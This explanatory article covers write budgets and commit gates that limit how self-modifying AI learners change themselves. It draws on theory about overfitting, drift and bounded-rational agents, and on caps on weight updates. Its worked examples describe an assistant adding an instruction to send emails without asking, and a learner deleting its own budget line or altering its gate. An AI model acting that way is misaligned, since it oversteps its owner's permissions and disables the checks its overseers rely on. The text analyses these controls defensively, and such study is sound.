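# Write budgets and two-step commit rules as limits on self-modification in learning systems

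## What are write budgets and two-step commit rules?

A write budget is a cap on how much, how fast or how often a learning system may change itself. Under a two-step commit rule, the system proposes a change, which takes effect only after a separate check confirms it. Both are ways to keep a self-changing system, such as an AI agent that edits its own instructions or retrains its own model, from changing faster or further than anyone can follow. A budget limits the amount of change regardless of quality, while a commit rule checks the quality of each change but doesn't limit how many accumulate.

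### What a learner can write

Here, a learner is a system whose weights, memory, instructions or code change through its own activity. Its state is everything stored in it that affects how it will behave next. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, express the update as $s_{t+1} = \Phi(s_t, E_t)$, where the next state depends on the present state $s_t$ and the evidence $E_t$ available to the learner, such as a batch of data or test results. A write is any change to the state that persists and affects later behaviour, so saving a note for next week counts as a write but answering a user does not.

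The slowest writes usually go to the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A training run can take weeks, but it doesn't have to. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model writes short programs that alter chosen blocks of its own weights, and the surrounding software checks every block before storing it. Weights are also the hardest thing to inspect. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading a million changed numbers, so inspection mostly means running the model and observing its behavior.

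Stored memory (notes, records of past conversations, facts about a user) changes within seconds. A person can read it, but cannot easily tell how strongly a given note will affect a later answer. Deleting a note is easier than deleting what the learner did and wrote under its influence. Information stored as text can also end up in the weights. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent that turns material from its recent work into question-and-answer examples and trains an addition to its weights on them.

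Prompts and skills are the easiest parts of a learning system to modify. A prompt is text that a language model receives before each task, and a skill is a document of procedures for some kind of work. Edits take effect from the next task, anyone can compare the old and new text line by line, and restoring the old file is quick. Program code, meaning the tools and control loops around the model, is similar, but a change may require a restart, and its side effects are harder to predict from reading the code.

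In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gives some of these differences rough scores from 0 to 1, based on judgement rather than measurement. For ease of reversal, an agent's self-description file gets 0.95, its memory 0.35 and its weights 0.10. The scores for speed and visibility fall in the same order. The reversal score for weights seems too low for a developer who keeps checkpoints, since a saved copy restores the old weights exactly, but about right for one who doesn't.

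Finally, a learner can write to its own update rule, the procedure $\Phi$ that produces all its other writes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) gives a working example in which one process improves the text that a model works from, and a second process improves the skill that the first one uses. A write to the update rule may have no visible effect at first, because it acts through later writes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin also distinguish the part of the learner that selects and approves edits. A learner that can write to that part can change the conditions for accepting every later write.

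### How the two limits work

A write budget needs a measure of distance between two versions of the learner. For text, the measure can be the number of changed lines. For weights, it can be the square root of the summed squared differences between old and new values. A third option is to put the same questions to both versions and measure how far their answers differ. These measures can give very different results. For example, deleting "not" from an instruction changes only one line of the file but may change the learner's behaviour a lot.

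Given a distance $d$, a budget can cap the size of each write, $d(s_t, s_{t+1}) \leq b$, the number of writes in a week, or the running total of all changes. It can also cap the distance from an anchor, which is a fixed earlier version $s_0$, so that $d(s_0, s_t) \leq D$. The running total is easy to confuse with the distance from the anchor, but it also counts changes that are later undone. If a learner adds a line on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday, its running total rises by two lines and its distance from the anchor is unchanged.

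Existing write budgets count different things. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) limits how many lines an agent may add to its own source code. The limit is 500 lines in the first round, then 441, 300, 159 and 100. Deletions don't count, so an agent could remove a safety check without using any of its budget. *PARALLEL* (2026), a method for training language models, caps "update mass", the sum of the strengths with which the model learns from each sample. This cap limits how hard training pushes on the weights but does not determine how far they move.

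In a two-step commit rule, the incumbent is the version now in force, and the candidate is its proposed replacement. A procedure called the gate either accepts the candidate, which then becomes the new incumbent, or rejects it and leaves the current incumbent in force. The word "commit" comes from databases, where a change that spans several machines takes effect only once all of them have confirmed that they can make it.

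Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set out the sequence for self-improving systems: propose a change, freeze the candidate, confirm it on fresh evidence, then commit. Freezing ensures that the version put into service is the one that passed the test. The robot-controlling agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) follows a similar routine at night, testing edits to itself against the previous night's version. It kept the one edit that had clear tests and a clear confirmation, and withdrew the rest.

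A gate also needs a way to score candidates. Loss measures how wrong a single output is, commonly on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (completely wrong). The average loss over all the cases the learner will meet matters most, but nobody can measure it directly, so the gate uses validation data, a limited set of cases set aside and not used to produce the change. A score on a limited set depends partly on luck, so the gate can make a false commit, which means accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent.

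Small chances of error add up over many decisions. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a worthless candidate, and the learner submits twenty worthless candidates to independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. An error budget limits the total probability of a false commit over the whole sequence and divides it among the tests, whereas a write budget limits the amount of change.

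A single gate can enforce both limits. Wang, Dorchen and Jin's "Two-Gate" rule accepts a candidate only if it beats the current version on validation data by a set margin and stays under a fixed cap on capacity, which is roughly the richness of the patterns the learner can fit. A gate can also cover several kinds of write. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a system for running personal AI on a user's own devices, applies one acceptance rule to weights, prompts, tool descriptions, memory configuration and runtime settings. An edit must improve the score on the group of failures it targets and must not lower the score on any other group by more than 1%.

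### An assistant that edits its own instructions

Suppose an office assistant works from a file of 60 instructions, one to a line, and may edit the file each night. Its owner sets a write budget: the assistant may change at most four lines a night, and the file may differ by at most twenty lines from the anchor, which is the version she approved in January. Under her commit rule, the assistant edits a copy of the file, then a separate program freezes the copy and runs the old and new files on the same 100 saved tasks. The new file replaces the old one only if it does better.

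| Proposed edit | Write budget alone | Commit rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file with a five-line summary | Stops it | Stops it if the summary does worse on the saved tasks |
| Change two lines on date formats, which breaks eleven tasks and fixes none | Lets it through | Stops it |
| Change two lines, which fixes five tasks and breaks three | Lets it through | Depends on how strict the gate is |
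| Reorganise thirty lines, which fixes twelve tasks and breaks none | Stops it | Lets it through |
| Make one more small, useful edit with twenty lines already changed since January | Stops it if it adds to the difference | Lets it through |
| Add one line: "send emails without asking first" | Lets it through | Lets it through if the tasks reward finished work and none checks for permission |

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a real edit like the one in the first row. A language model was rewriting the notes it had accumulated while working through a set of app-based tasks. In one step, it cut the notes from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1, below the 63.7 the system had scored with no notes. A limit of a few lines per write prevents that kind of collapse without any tests.

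A gate that requires only a higher total score accepts an edit that fixes five tasks and breaks three, but a stricter gate may reject it. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that the first kind of gate lets in lucky edits and hides what they break, because the average doesn't show losses on individual tasks. Their gate compares the two versions task by task and accepts an edit only if chance would rarely produce its record of wins and losses. Five wins and three losses fail this test, since a fair coin gives five or more heads in eight tosses about 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses pass, since a fair coin gives eight heads in eight tosses only about 0.4% of the time.

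The reorganised file shows a drawback of budgets, because it was a real improvement and the owner's cap blocked it before anyone examined it. She could raise the cap or let the assistant make the change over eight nights, though the twenty-line limit would stop it partway and the half-finished file might be worse than either the old or the new version. The line about emails is more troubling because it is short and scores well, so neither limit catches it. It would be caught only if someone had thought to include a test for permission among the saved tasks.

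*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published system to this toy assistant. One model proposes edits to a skill document that another model, with fixed weights, uses in its work. The default budget starts at four edits per step and declines to two, and the gate accepts a new document only if it scores strictly higher than the current one on held-back tasks.

### Other names for the same ideas

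Few papers use the term "write budget", and their names for the idea vary. *SkillOpt* calls its cap an "edit budget" or a "textual learning rate". *DUET* (2026), which trains a problem-solving agent and a grading agent together, also has an "edit budget", but it counts each unbroken block of changed text as one edit. It exempts the first update and allows an overshoot of up to 15%. *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) pairs a "mutation budget" with an "acceptance rule". Limits on writes to weights are usually called update constraints.

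Similar terms can also refer to other limits. The byte budgets in *WritePolicyBench* (2026) limit how much an agent may keep in memory, so an agent could replace much of its memory at every step and stay within budget. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* limits the number of test runs and code runs the model may use to search for an edit, but not the size of the edit.

Commit rules are also called "acceptance gates", "validation gates" or, in Wu and colleagues' work, a "statistical certificate". Error budgets are also called risk budgets or risk allocations. In medicine and other regulated fields, the related idea is change control, the practice of approving modifications to a product before they reach users. Wu and colleagues name a 2021 study by Feng and colleagues, on "automatic algorithmic change protocols" for medical prediction models, as a main forerunner.

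### Three meanings of "runaway"

Runaway self-modification occurs when a learning system changes itself faster than the changes can be corrected, and each change makes further change easier or less checked. The term covers at least three processes, and a system could undergo one without the others.

One risk is a compounding gain in capability, in which each improvement makes the learner better at improving itself and the pace picks up. The cap on the rate of writes is aimed at this risk. The commit rule isn't, because every candidate it accepts is supposed to be an improvement, and improvements drive the process. Even the rate cap is imprecise, because the number of lines or edits is a poor measure of capability. A single line that points the assistant to a better tool may add more than fifty lines of advice. The cap allows more time between changes but doesn't limit how much each change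 can do.

Another is gradual drift of goals or behaviour. Tallam uses the term "compositional drift" for updates that each look reasonable but add up to a course that nobody authorised. The cap on distance from an anchor is meant to limit drift. A nightly cap alone would not prevent it, since changing four lines a night could replace all sixty in fifteen nights. A gate helps if its validation tasks happen to measure whatever is drifting, but a lenient gate can make matters worse. The rule in *Before the Next Rollout* allows the average validation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to fall by up to 0.05 from the current version's score. In the worst case, ten such drops in a row would lower the score by 0.5 without breaking the rule.

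The third is loss of the ability to correct the system, because the old versions are gone or the check no longer works. A two-step commit rule is partly meant to prevent this by keeping the incumbent in force while the test runs. If the system also saves each incumbent, a rollback can restore an earlier saved state. But the rule works only if the learner cannot alter or bypass the gate, a condition called gate integrity. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite. Wang, Dorchen and Jin's guarantee also depends on gate integrity. They acknowledge that a guard the learner can edit needs its own guard, and they do not claim to solve this regress. Write budgets depend on the same condition. If the office assistant's four-line limit is itself a line in the file that the assistant may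 edit, the assistant can remove the limit with one permitted edit.

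## Why does a learner that accepts only improvements need a budget?

A learner that accepts only improvements still needs a budget because it can measure improvement only on a limited set of cases. The more freely it can change itself, the easier it becomes to find a change that does well on those cases by luck. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this claim and derive from it a cap on how flexible the learner may become. A separate argument, from the theory of rational agents, concerns an agent that chooses its own future behaviour with slightly imperfect judgement.

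### When a better fit stops being an improvement

Wang and colleagues use a polynomial classifier as their test case, and a version with one variable shows the problem. The learner labels each point on a line "yes" or "no" according to whether the polynomial is positive or negative there. A polynomial of degree 1 crosses zero at most once, so the learner can only split the line into one "yes" part and one "no" part. A polynomial of degree $k$ can cross zero up to $k$ times.

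After each round of training on the same examples, the learner may raise the degree of its polynomial by one. Polynomials of degree up to 4 include all those of degree 3, so the best fit to the examples never gets worse and usually gets a little better. With 150 examples at different positions, a polynomial of degree 149 can match every label, including the wrong ones. By then the learner has memorised its data, even though each step looked like an improvement.

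The standard measure of this flexibility, or capacity, is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It applies to a family of predictors, which are fixed rules that give an answer for each input. The VC dimension is the largest number of points on which the family can produce every possible pattern of "yes" and "no". For polynomials of degree $k$ on a line it is $k+1$, because such a polynomial can cross zero at most $k$ times. The hardest pattern, strict alternation, needs $k$ crossings on $k+1$ points and $k+1$ crossings on $k+2$ points.

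Capacity determines how far a score can stray from the truth. Let $R(h)$ be the true risk of a predictor $h$, meaning its average loss over all the cases it will meet, and let $\hat{R}(h)$ be its average loss on a sample of $n$ cases. If the family has VC dimension $K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every predictor in it satisfies

$$|R(h)-\hat{R}(h)| \leq c\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

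where $c$ is a constant. The bound holds for the whole family at once. Doubling the capacity calls for roughly twice as many cases, and halving the error calls for four times as many.

Each edit a self-modifying learner makes can change which predictors are available, so its family of predictors isn't fixed. The relevant family contains every predictor the learner could reach through a sequence of edits that its rule would accept. Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability if and only if this reachable family has a finite VC dimension. This guarantee means that for any accuracy and confidence you choose, some number of examples is enough, whatever distribution the cases come from.

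The "if" half follows from the bound above. When the reachable family has VC dimension $K$, the bound covers every predictor the learner might adopt, so a sample of a known size is enough. For the "only if" half, suppose the capacity has no limit. Then for any number $k$, the learner can reach a version with capacity of at least $k$, which in the worst case needs a number of examples proportional to $k$, so no fixed sample is enough for every $k$. For example, if a learner can produce any pattern on 1,000 points and has seen the labels of 500, a perfect fit on those gives it no information about the other 500.

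The limit has to apply to all the reachable predictors together. An earlier version of the paper capped each version of the learner separately and assumed in an appendix that all of them fit inside one bounded family. A later version puts the condition on the combined family. A simple example shows why this matters. A learner that holds one rule at a time has zero capacity at every moment, because one rule produces one pattern. Suppose the true labels are coin tosses, and the learner keeps changing its answers on random slices of the inputs, accepting a change whenever its score on 60 held-back cases goes up. Eventually it gets all 60 right while still being wrong half the time on everything else. It never saw the held-back labels, but it learned them from which edits were accepted and which were rejected.

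In the earlier version, the learner had an obvious reason to increase its capacity, because its utility included a bonus for capacity itself. The later version states the theorem for any "fit-monotone" utility, one that never falls as the fit improves. The polynomial example doesn't need the bonus either, at least until the learner has memorised all its examples, and by then it has already overfitted.

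### The Two-Gate rule

The Two-Gate rule has a validation gate and a capacity gate, and a candidate must pass both. The validation gate requires

$$\hat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) \leq \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon+\tau),$$

where $\hat{R}_V$ is the average loss on the validation data. The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that the bound allows in any predictor's validation score, and $\tau$ is the real gain that the owner demands. The capacity gate requires the new version to stay inside a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most $K(m)$, a cap that may depend on the number $m$ of training examples.

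The margin contains $2\varepsilon$ because luck can affect both scores. The candidate may look better than it is by $\varepsilon$, and the incumbent may look worse than it is by the same amount. Even then the real gain is at least $\tau$:

$$R(h_{\text{new}}) \leq \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}})+\varepsilon \leq \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}})-\varepsilon-\tau \leq R(h_{\text{old}})-\tau.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.02$, for example, the candidate's loss must be at least 0.04 lower than the incumbent's.

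The owner has to fix the capped family before anyone sees the validation data, since $\varepsilon$ depends on the family. Someone who picked the family afterwards could pick one that happens to fit those data, and the bound would no longer hold. Fixing the family first allows the same validation data to be used for any number of candidates. A single bound covers the whole family, so the chance of any false commit among them stays below a fixed $\delta$.

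The rule also limits how many edits the learner can ever accept. Each accepted edit takes at least $\tau$ off the true risk, and the risk can't fall below $R^*$, the lowest value that any predictor in the capped family attains. After $N$ accepted edits the risk is therefore at most $R(h_0)-N\tau$ and at least $R^*$, which gives

$$N \leq \frac{R(h_0)-R^*}{\tau}.$$

If the initial risk is 0.30, the best attainable risk $R^*$ is 0.10 and $\tau$ is 0.02, the learner can accept at most ten edits. Usually nobody knows $R^*$, but risk can't be below zero, so the owner can still be sure the learner will accept at most fifteen edits. If $\tau$ is zero, this formula gives no limit, but the validation gate still does. Each accepted edit must lower the loss on the same validation data by at least $2\varepsilon$, and that loss can't fall below zero, so the learner can accept at most $\hat{R}_V(h_0)/(2\varepsilon)$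 edits.

Requiring a minimum gain from every edit imposes a write budget without anyone having to set one separately. This prevents one kind of drift, in which a learner makes endless edits that leave its performance about the same. It doesn't limit the size of an edit within the capped family or the number of rejected proposals.

The gate also rejects some real improvements. A candidate is certain to pass only if its true gain is at least $4\varepsilon+\tau$, or 0.06 with the numbers above. Real gains between 0.02 and 0.06 may or may not pass, depending on chance. The learner is not guaranteed to find the best version of itself either. In the later version of the paper, the final predictor is guaranteed to come close to the best one available to the final version of the learner, which may be much worse than the best in the capped family.

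Wang and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data with 150 training cases, 60 validation cases and 1,000 test cases, and flipped 35% of the labels. The learner could raise the degree of its polynomial step by step up to 30. A "destructive" policy accepted any increase that didn't worsen the training loss, while the Two-Gate policy applied both gates. Over five runs, the destructive policy ended with a test loss of 0.409 and the Two-Gate policy with 0.350, which is about 14% lower (they report 17%, which is the difference divided by the smaller loss).

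The result fits the theory but gives little support for the capacity cap, because the destructive policy lacked both the cap and the validation margin. The cap was set at 31, and a polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has a VC dimension of 31. If the experiment measured capacity by VC dimension, the cap never rejected anything and every rejection came from the validation margin.

That margin was very strict. The constant $c$ was set to 0.10, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.075, so a candidate had to get at least ten more of the 60 validation cases right than the incumbent. Such a rule probably accepts one or two edits and then no more. With $c = 1$, the required gain would have exceeded the maximum possible gain.

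### What kind of budget the theorem supports

A write budget on an instruction file can also cap a learner's capacity, because it limits how many different files the learner could write. A family of $N$ predictors can produce at most $N$ patterns of yes-or-no labels on any set of points, and a VC dimension of $n$ requires all $2^n$ patterns on some set of $n$ points, so the family's VC dimension is at most $\log_2 N$. If the office assistant's language model stays fixed and each instruction file leads to one definite set of answers, then $N$ is at most the number of files the assistant could write.

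If the assistant may add up to twenty lines from a list of 1,000 approved ones, there are about $2^{138}$ possible files and its capacity is at most 138. If it may write any twenty lines of fifteen words from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the limit rises to about 4,700. If its owner caps only the number of lines added per night, the file can grow forever and this count gives no limit. So the theorem supports a cap on the total distance from an anchor, but not a nightly cap on its own.

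Even the tighter of these budgets needs a lot of data. For a family of $N$ predictors scored on $n$ saved tasks, a standard bound on the error of a validation score is $\varepsilon=\sqrt{(\ln N+\ln(2/\delta))/(2n)}$, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The owner in the example has 100 saved tasks. To get $\varepsilon$ down to 0.05 with 95% confidence, she would need about 20,000 for the approved lines and about 650,000 for the free text.

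A learner that can edit several parts of itself needs one cap on its total capacity, because separate caps on each part don't account for the ways the parts combine. Ten prompts and ten sets of tools, for example, make a hundred combinations. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking a substitute for capacity, such as the number of weights in a network or functions in a tool library, and letting the cap grow with the square root of the amount of training data. They leave open how to compute a reliable upper limit for such combinations.

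A cap on growth also doesn't stop a learner from shrinking its capacity. In one of the paper's examples, a learner moves itself onto a machine with a fixed, finite memory and can then no longer learn where a threshold lies among the whole numbers, although the family of such thresholds has a VC dimension of only 1. The validation gate could reject this move, but the capacity gate would allow it.

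### Large networks and changing tasks

The most obvious objection is that neural networks often do well with far more capacity than this theory allows. For ReLU networks, a common type, the usual upper bound on VC dimension is proportional to $W \log W$, where $W$ is the number of weights. If the constants are 1, a network with a million weights would need over five billion validation cases to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.05. Developers collect far fewer, and their networks still work. The theorem's guarantee must hold for every possible distribution, but real data are much easier to learn from than the worst case, so a system can lose the guarantee and still learn.

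Wang and colleagues accept that a single oversized model may generalise well, but they argue that a learner which expands its capacity over hundreds of edits accumulates risk, which the helpful tendencies of ordinary training can't remove. Their evidence is the polynomial experiment, which used no neural network and raised the degree at most thirty times. The part of their argument that applies best to large networks is that any kind of learner can overfit a validation set by trying many candidates against it. A capacity cap is one remedy. Another is to test each candidate on fresh data, which doesn't require estimating a network's capacity.

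The assumption that the cases are independent and come from a fixed distribution is harder to give up, because both the validation gate and the capacity gate depend on it. An agent at work rarely meets such cases. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a Carnegie Mellon thesis from 2026, concerns agents that meet each task only once, in sequence, where actions have lasting consequences and a second try may be impossible. An agent's edits can also change the tasks it gets next. If the office assistant gets better at scheduling, its owner will probably send it more scheduling, and the tasks she saved in January will no longer represent its work. The $\varepsilon$ computed from those tasks then bounds the error only on the old mix of work.

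### An agent that chooses its own successor

Time is central to the second argument. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that the ability to rewrite itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent. Such an agent always picks the best action and judges the future by its present goals, so it would never choose a worse successor. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the same ability can harm an agent that is only nearly perfect.

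In their model, the agent makes two choices at each step. It picks an action in the world, and it picks the policy, meaning the rule from past events to actions, that will make its next choice. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$, so that each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible total is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. An agent is an $\varepsilon$-optimizer if its choice brings the expected total to within $\varepsilon$ of the best available. (This $\varepsilon$ is an error in the agent's decisions and has nothing to do with validation scores.)

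The theorem applies to an agent that is an $\varepsilon$-optimizer at the first step. By step $t$, the policy it has switched to may be worse than its original policy, on average, by as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the possible loss starts at 0.01, doubles about every 69 steps, and reaches the maximum of 100 after about 917 steps.

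The growth comes from discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the first step, so an agent that tolerates an error of 0.01 today will tolerate a total loss far enough in the future. Tětek and colleagues construct such an agent. With these numbers, it earns full utility for 917 steps, switching to a new policy at each one, and then earns nothing forever. A single small error at the start is enough to cause this, even if errors don't compound. The bound also applies only on average, so the agent could lose almost everything at the second step after a one-in-10,000 event and still count as an $\varepsilon$-optimizer.

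Only one of the four imperfections gets worse with time in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong goals, a slightly wrong model of the world or too steep a discount, the worst-case loss stays the same however long it runs, though it can still be large. With the same $\gamma$, goals that are off by up to 0.01 per step cause a loss of at most 2 out of 100. If the probabilities in the agent's beliefs are off by up to 0.01, the bound on the loss is 99.5, and the true worst case is at least half of that. Such an agent may do very badly, but the ability to self-modify doesn't make it any worse.

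The theorem also assumes that the agent's goals and beliefs take no account of self-modification as such, that its edits have no direct effect on the world, and that no operator steps in to correct it. Above all, it assumes that the agent can switch to any policy it can name, at any step. Tětek and colleagues defend this condition by pointing out that an agent in a complex world might turn a limited ability to edit itself into a nearly unlimited one over time. If so, a cap on each step only delays the problem, and a cap on total distance does more. But no cap on the size or number of edits is sure to help, since a single edit could install a policy that works well for 917 steps and then stops doing so. The theorem also describes a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that real agents would deteriorate like this.

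An agent that can't edit itself can fail in the same way as one that can. A policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so a fixed policy could also work for 917 steps and then stop, and still be an $\varepsilon$-optimizer at the first step. An agent that can't edit itself is safe only if its judgement stays within $\varepsilon$ at every later step. It is reasonable to expect this of a procedure that runs unchanged, but a self-edit can undo it.

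By the same reasoning, if a check confirmed every 69 steps that the agent was still an $\varepsilon$-optimizer, the average loss in the example would never go much above 0.02. But the check would have to evaluate the agent's whole future. A gate that scores only present tasks would pass the agent in the example every time until step 918.

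## How can changes to a model's weights be capped?

A cap on weight changes can limit the size of each training step, the distance between the old and new weights, the difference between the old and new models' answers, or the directions in which the weights may move. Caps on step size and distance take little compute and cover every weight, but changes of the same size can affect behaviour by very different amounts. Caps on answers track behaviour more closely, but only on the measured prompts. A newer method computes a region of weight settings that all pass a given test. It gives the strongest guarantee, but so far only for small networks and the last layer of larger ones.

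### Step size and distance

Training usually works by gradient descent. At step $t$, the training program computes the gradient $g_t$, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights $\theta$ a little the opposite way:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta_t g_t.$$

Capping the step size, or learning rate, $\eta_t$ doesn't by itself limit how far the weights move, because a small step size multiplied by a long gradient can still give a long step. Developers therefore also clip the gradient, shortening it to length $G$ whenever it is longer than that. No step can then be longer than $\eta_t G$.

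Adding up these lengths gives a limit on the total distance after $K$ steps. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, a largely theoretical report on learners that keep their adaptable weights apart from their memory, state it as

$$\|\theta_K-\theta_0\|\leq\sum_{t=1}^{K}\eta_t G.$$

With a step size of 0.001 and a gradient limit of 1, for example, 10,000 steps can move the weights at most 10 units from where they began. The actual distance is usually much shorter because the steps partly cancel out. The bound doesn't measure progress, since a learner whose weights never change also satisfies it.

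This arithmetic applies to plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so each weight can move by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step, however small its gradient is. In a model with seven billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00002, a single step can move the weights a Euclidean distance of about 1.7.

Capping the distance directly is simpler. The owner picks a radius $r$ around an anchor $\theta_0$, and whenever a step takes the weights outside it, the software pulls them straight back to the edge:

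$$\theta\leftarrow\theta_0+r\,\frac{\theta-\theta_0}{\|\theta-\theta_0\|}.$$

This requires no test data and works with any training method. The difficulty is choosing $r$, because how far the weights move is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changes. For example, ReLU units pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. In a network of these units, multiplying the weights and biases that feed into one layer by 10 and dividing the weights that lead out of it by 10 moves the weights a long way without changing any output. But a tiny change to a single weight near the output can flip every close decision.

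Some methods restrict changes to important weights more tightly. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method for reducing forgetting, multiplies the squared change in each weight by an estimate of how much the old task depends on that weight, then adds the total to the training loss as a penalty. A penalty is weaker than a cap because training can still change an important weight a lot if doing so lowers the new task's loss by more than it raises the penalty.

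### A budget for the sum of all steps

The sum of the step sizes also limits overfitting. Wang and colleagues, whose Two-Gate rule caps a learner's capacity, prove this as a separate result. Let $M=\sum_t\eta_t$ be the cumulative step size of a learner that trains on $m$ examples. Its true risk exceeds its training loss, on average, by at most

$$\frac{2LG}{m}\,M e^{\beta M}.$$

Here $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit of distance between weights, $G$ is the greatest length of a gradient, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change.

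The proof compares two training runs that start from the same weights and draw examples in the same order from datasets that differ in only one example. At each step, the runs have a $1/m$ chance of drawing the example that differs, which can push their weights apart by at most $2G\eta_t$. At every other step they use the same example, and the distance between their weights grows by a factor of at most $1+\beta\eta_t$. The pushes add up and the growth compounds, which produces the exponential. If replacing one example hardly changes the final model, the model can't have memorised much about any of them, so its training loss is close to its true risk.

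With $L=G=\beta=1$ and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.0005 at $M=1$, 0.15 at $M=5$ and 44 at $M=10$. The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is useless above about $M=6.6$. Ten times as many examples would raise that limit only to about 8.7, so collecting more data increases the usable budget very little.

The theorem also requires that the step schedule not depend on the training sample, so replacing one example with another must leave every step size unchanged. A schedule fixed in advance satisfies this condition, but it is awkward for a self-modifying learner. Adjusting the step size or stopping in response to training loss violates it, as does using Adam, which scales its steps by the gradients it has already computed.

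Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only overfitting. A learner with a small $M$ will do about as well on new cases as on its training cases, but this doesn't help if it picks up harmful behavior from the training cases. If the learner receives an independent sample every month, it can start a new budget each month and keep the guarantee, so a cap on $M$ for each sample doesn't limit drift over years.

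### Capping the change in answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so a developer can compare the probabilities before and after an update. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})=\sum_a p_{\text{new}}(a)\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(a)},$$

where the sum runs over all answers $a$. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one rarely gave. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a plainer limit: no event's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 therefore keeps every probability within 0.1 of its old value.

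This cap can be loose for rare harms. By the formula above, a divergence of 0.02 allows an answer that the old model gave once in a million times to appear about once in 350, an almost 3,000-fold increase within the cap. KL divergence also adds up across the tokens of a text. If each of the 500 tokens in an answer may contribute 0.02, the whole answer may have a divergence of 10, and Pinsker's inequality then gives no limit.

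Zou and Donz stress that the bound applies to one prompt history at a time, and that a small divergence on the training prompts doesn't guarantee a small divergence on others. They also prove that no real change is harmless by every standard. If the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones at all, some set of answers has become less likely, and anyone who values those answers is worse off. Lowering the learning rate therefore can't make an update safe for every purpose.

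### Caps per step and caps from an anchor

Suppose a learner retrains every night, and its owner allows a KL divergence of 0.0002 between one night's version and the next. That limits the drift to 0.01 a night. Zou and Donz show that the nightly limits add up, so if $\kappa_i$ is the divergence allowed on night $i$, the total drift after $K$ nights is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_i}{2}}.$$

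After 100 nights the sum reaches 1, and a limit of 1 on a change in probability is no limit.

If every night's change goes the same way, the model can move from giving a certain answer 1% of the time to giving it 99% of the time in about 140 nights without ever exceeding the nightly cap, so the danger is not just a weakness of the bound. If the owner instead requires a divergence of at most 0.02 from the version she approved in January, every probability stays within 0.1 of its January value, however many nights pass. An answer that had a 1% probability in January stays below 4%.

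The allowed drift grows with the square root of the allowed divergence, so cutting the divergence to a hundredth cuts the drift only to a tenth. A hundred small steps can therefore go ten times as far as one large step with the same total divergence.

An anchored cap eventually stops a learner from changing, even when there is good reason for it to continue. The owner can then approve a new anchor, but each new anchor allows further change up to the full limit. If she moves the anchor every month and keeps the limit at 0.02, the combined bound no longer rules anything out after ten months. Moving the anchor therefore deserves a more careful check than any other write.

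Caps of both kinds have been used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman et al., 2015) capped the average KL divergence between each new version of the model and the previous one. The cap was meant to keep training stable, because the method estimates the value of a change from the old version's behaviour, and such estimates become unreliable when the new version behaves very differently. Proximal policy optimisation, a simpler method that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead stops giving extra credit for changing an action's probability, usually once the new probability is 20% above or below the old one, though larger changes are still possible.

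Language-model developers kept the clipping, which applies to each step, and often add a penalty for KL divergence from a fixed reference model, which discourages drift over the whole run. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops the penalty because such models have to move far from where they start. *ProRL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent version of the model.

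### Blocking some directions

A cap on distance treats all directions of change alike, although some matter much more for safety than others. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, block changes in the directions that a model uses when it refuses harmful requests. They run the original model on harmful prompts that it refuses, and record the vectors that enter a given layer as the columns of a matrix $X$. If the layer has weights $W$, a change $\Delta W$ leaves the layer's output for those recorded inputs the same when $\Delta W X=0$.

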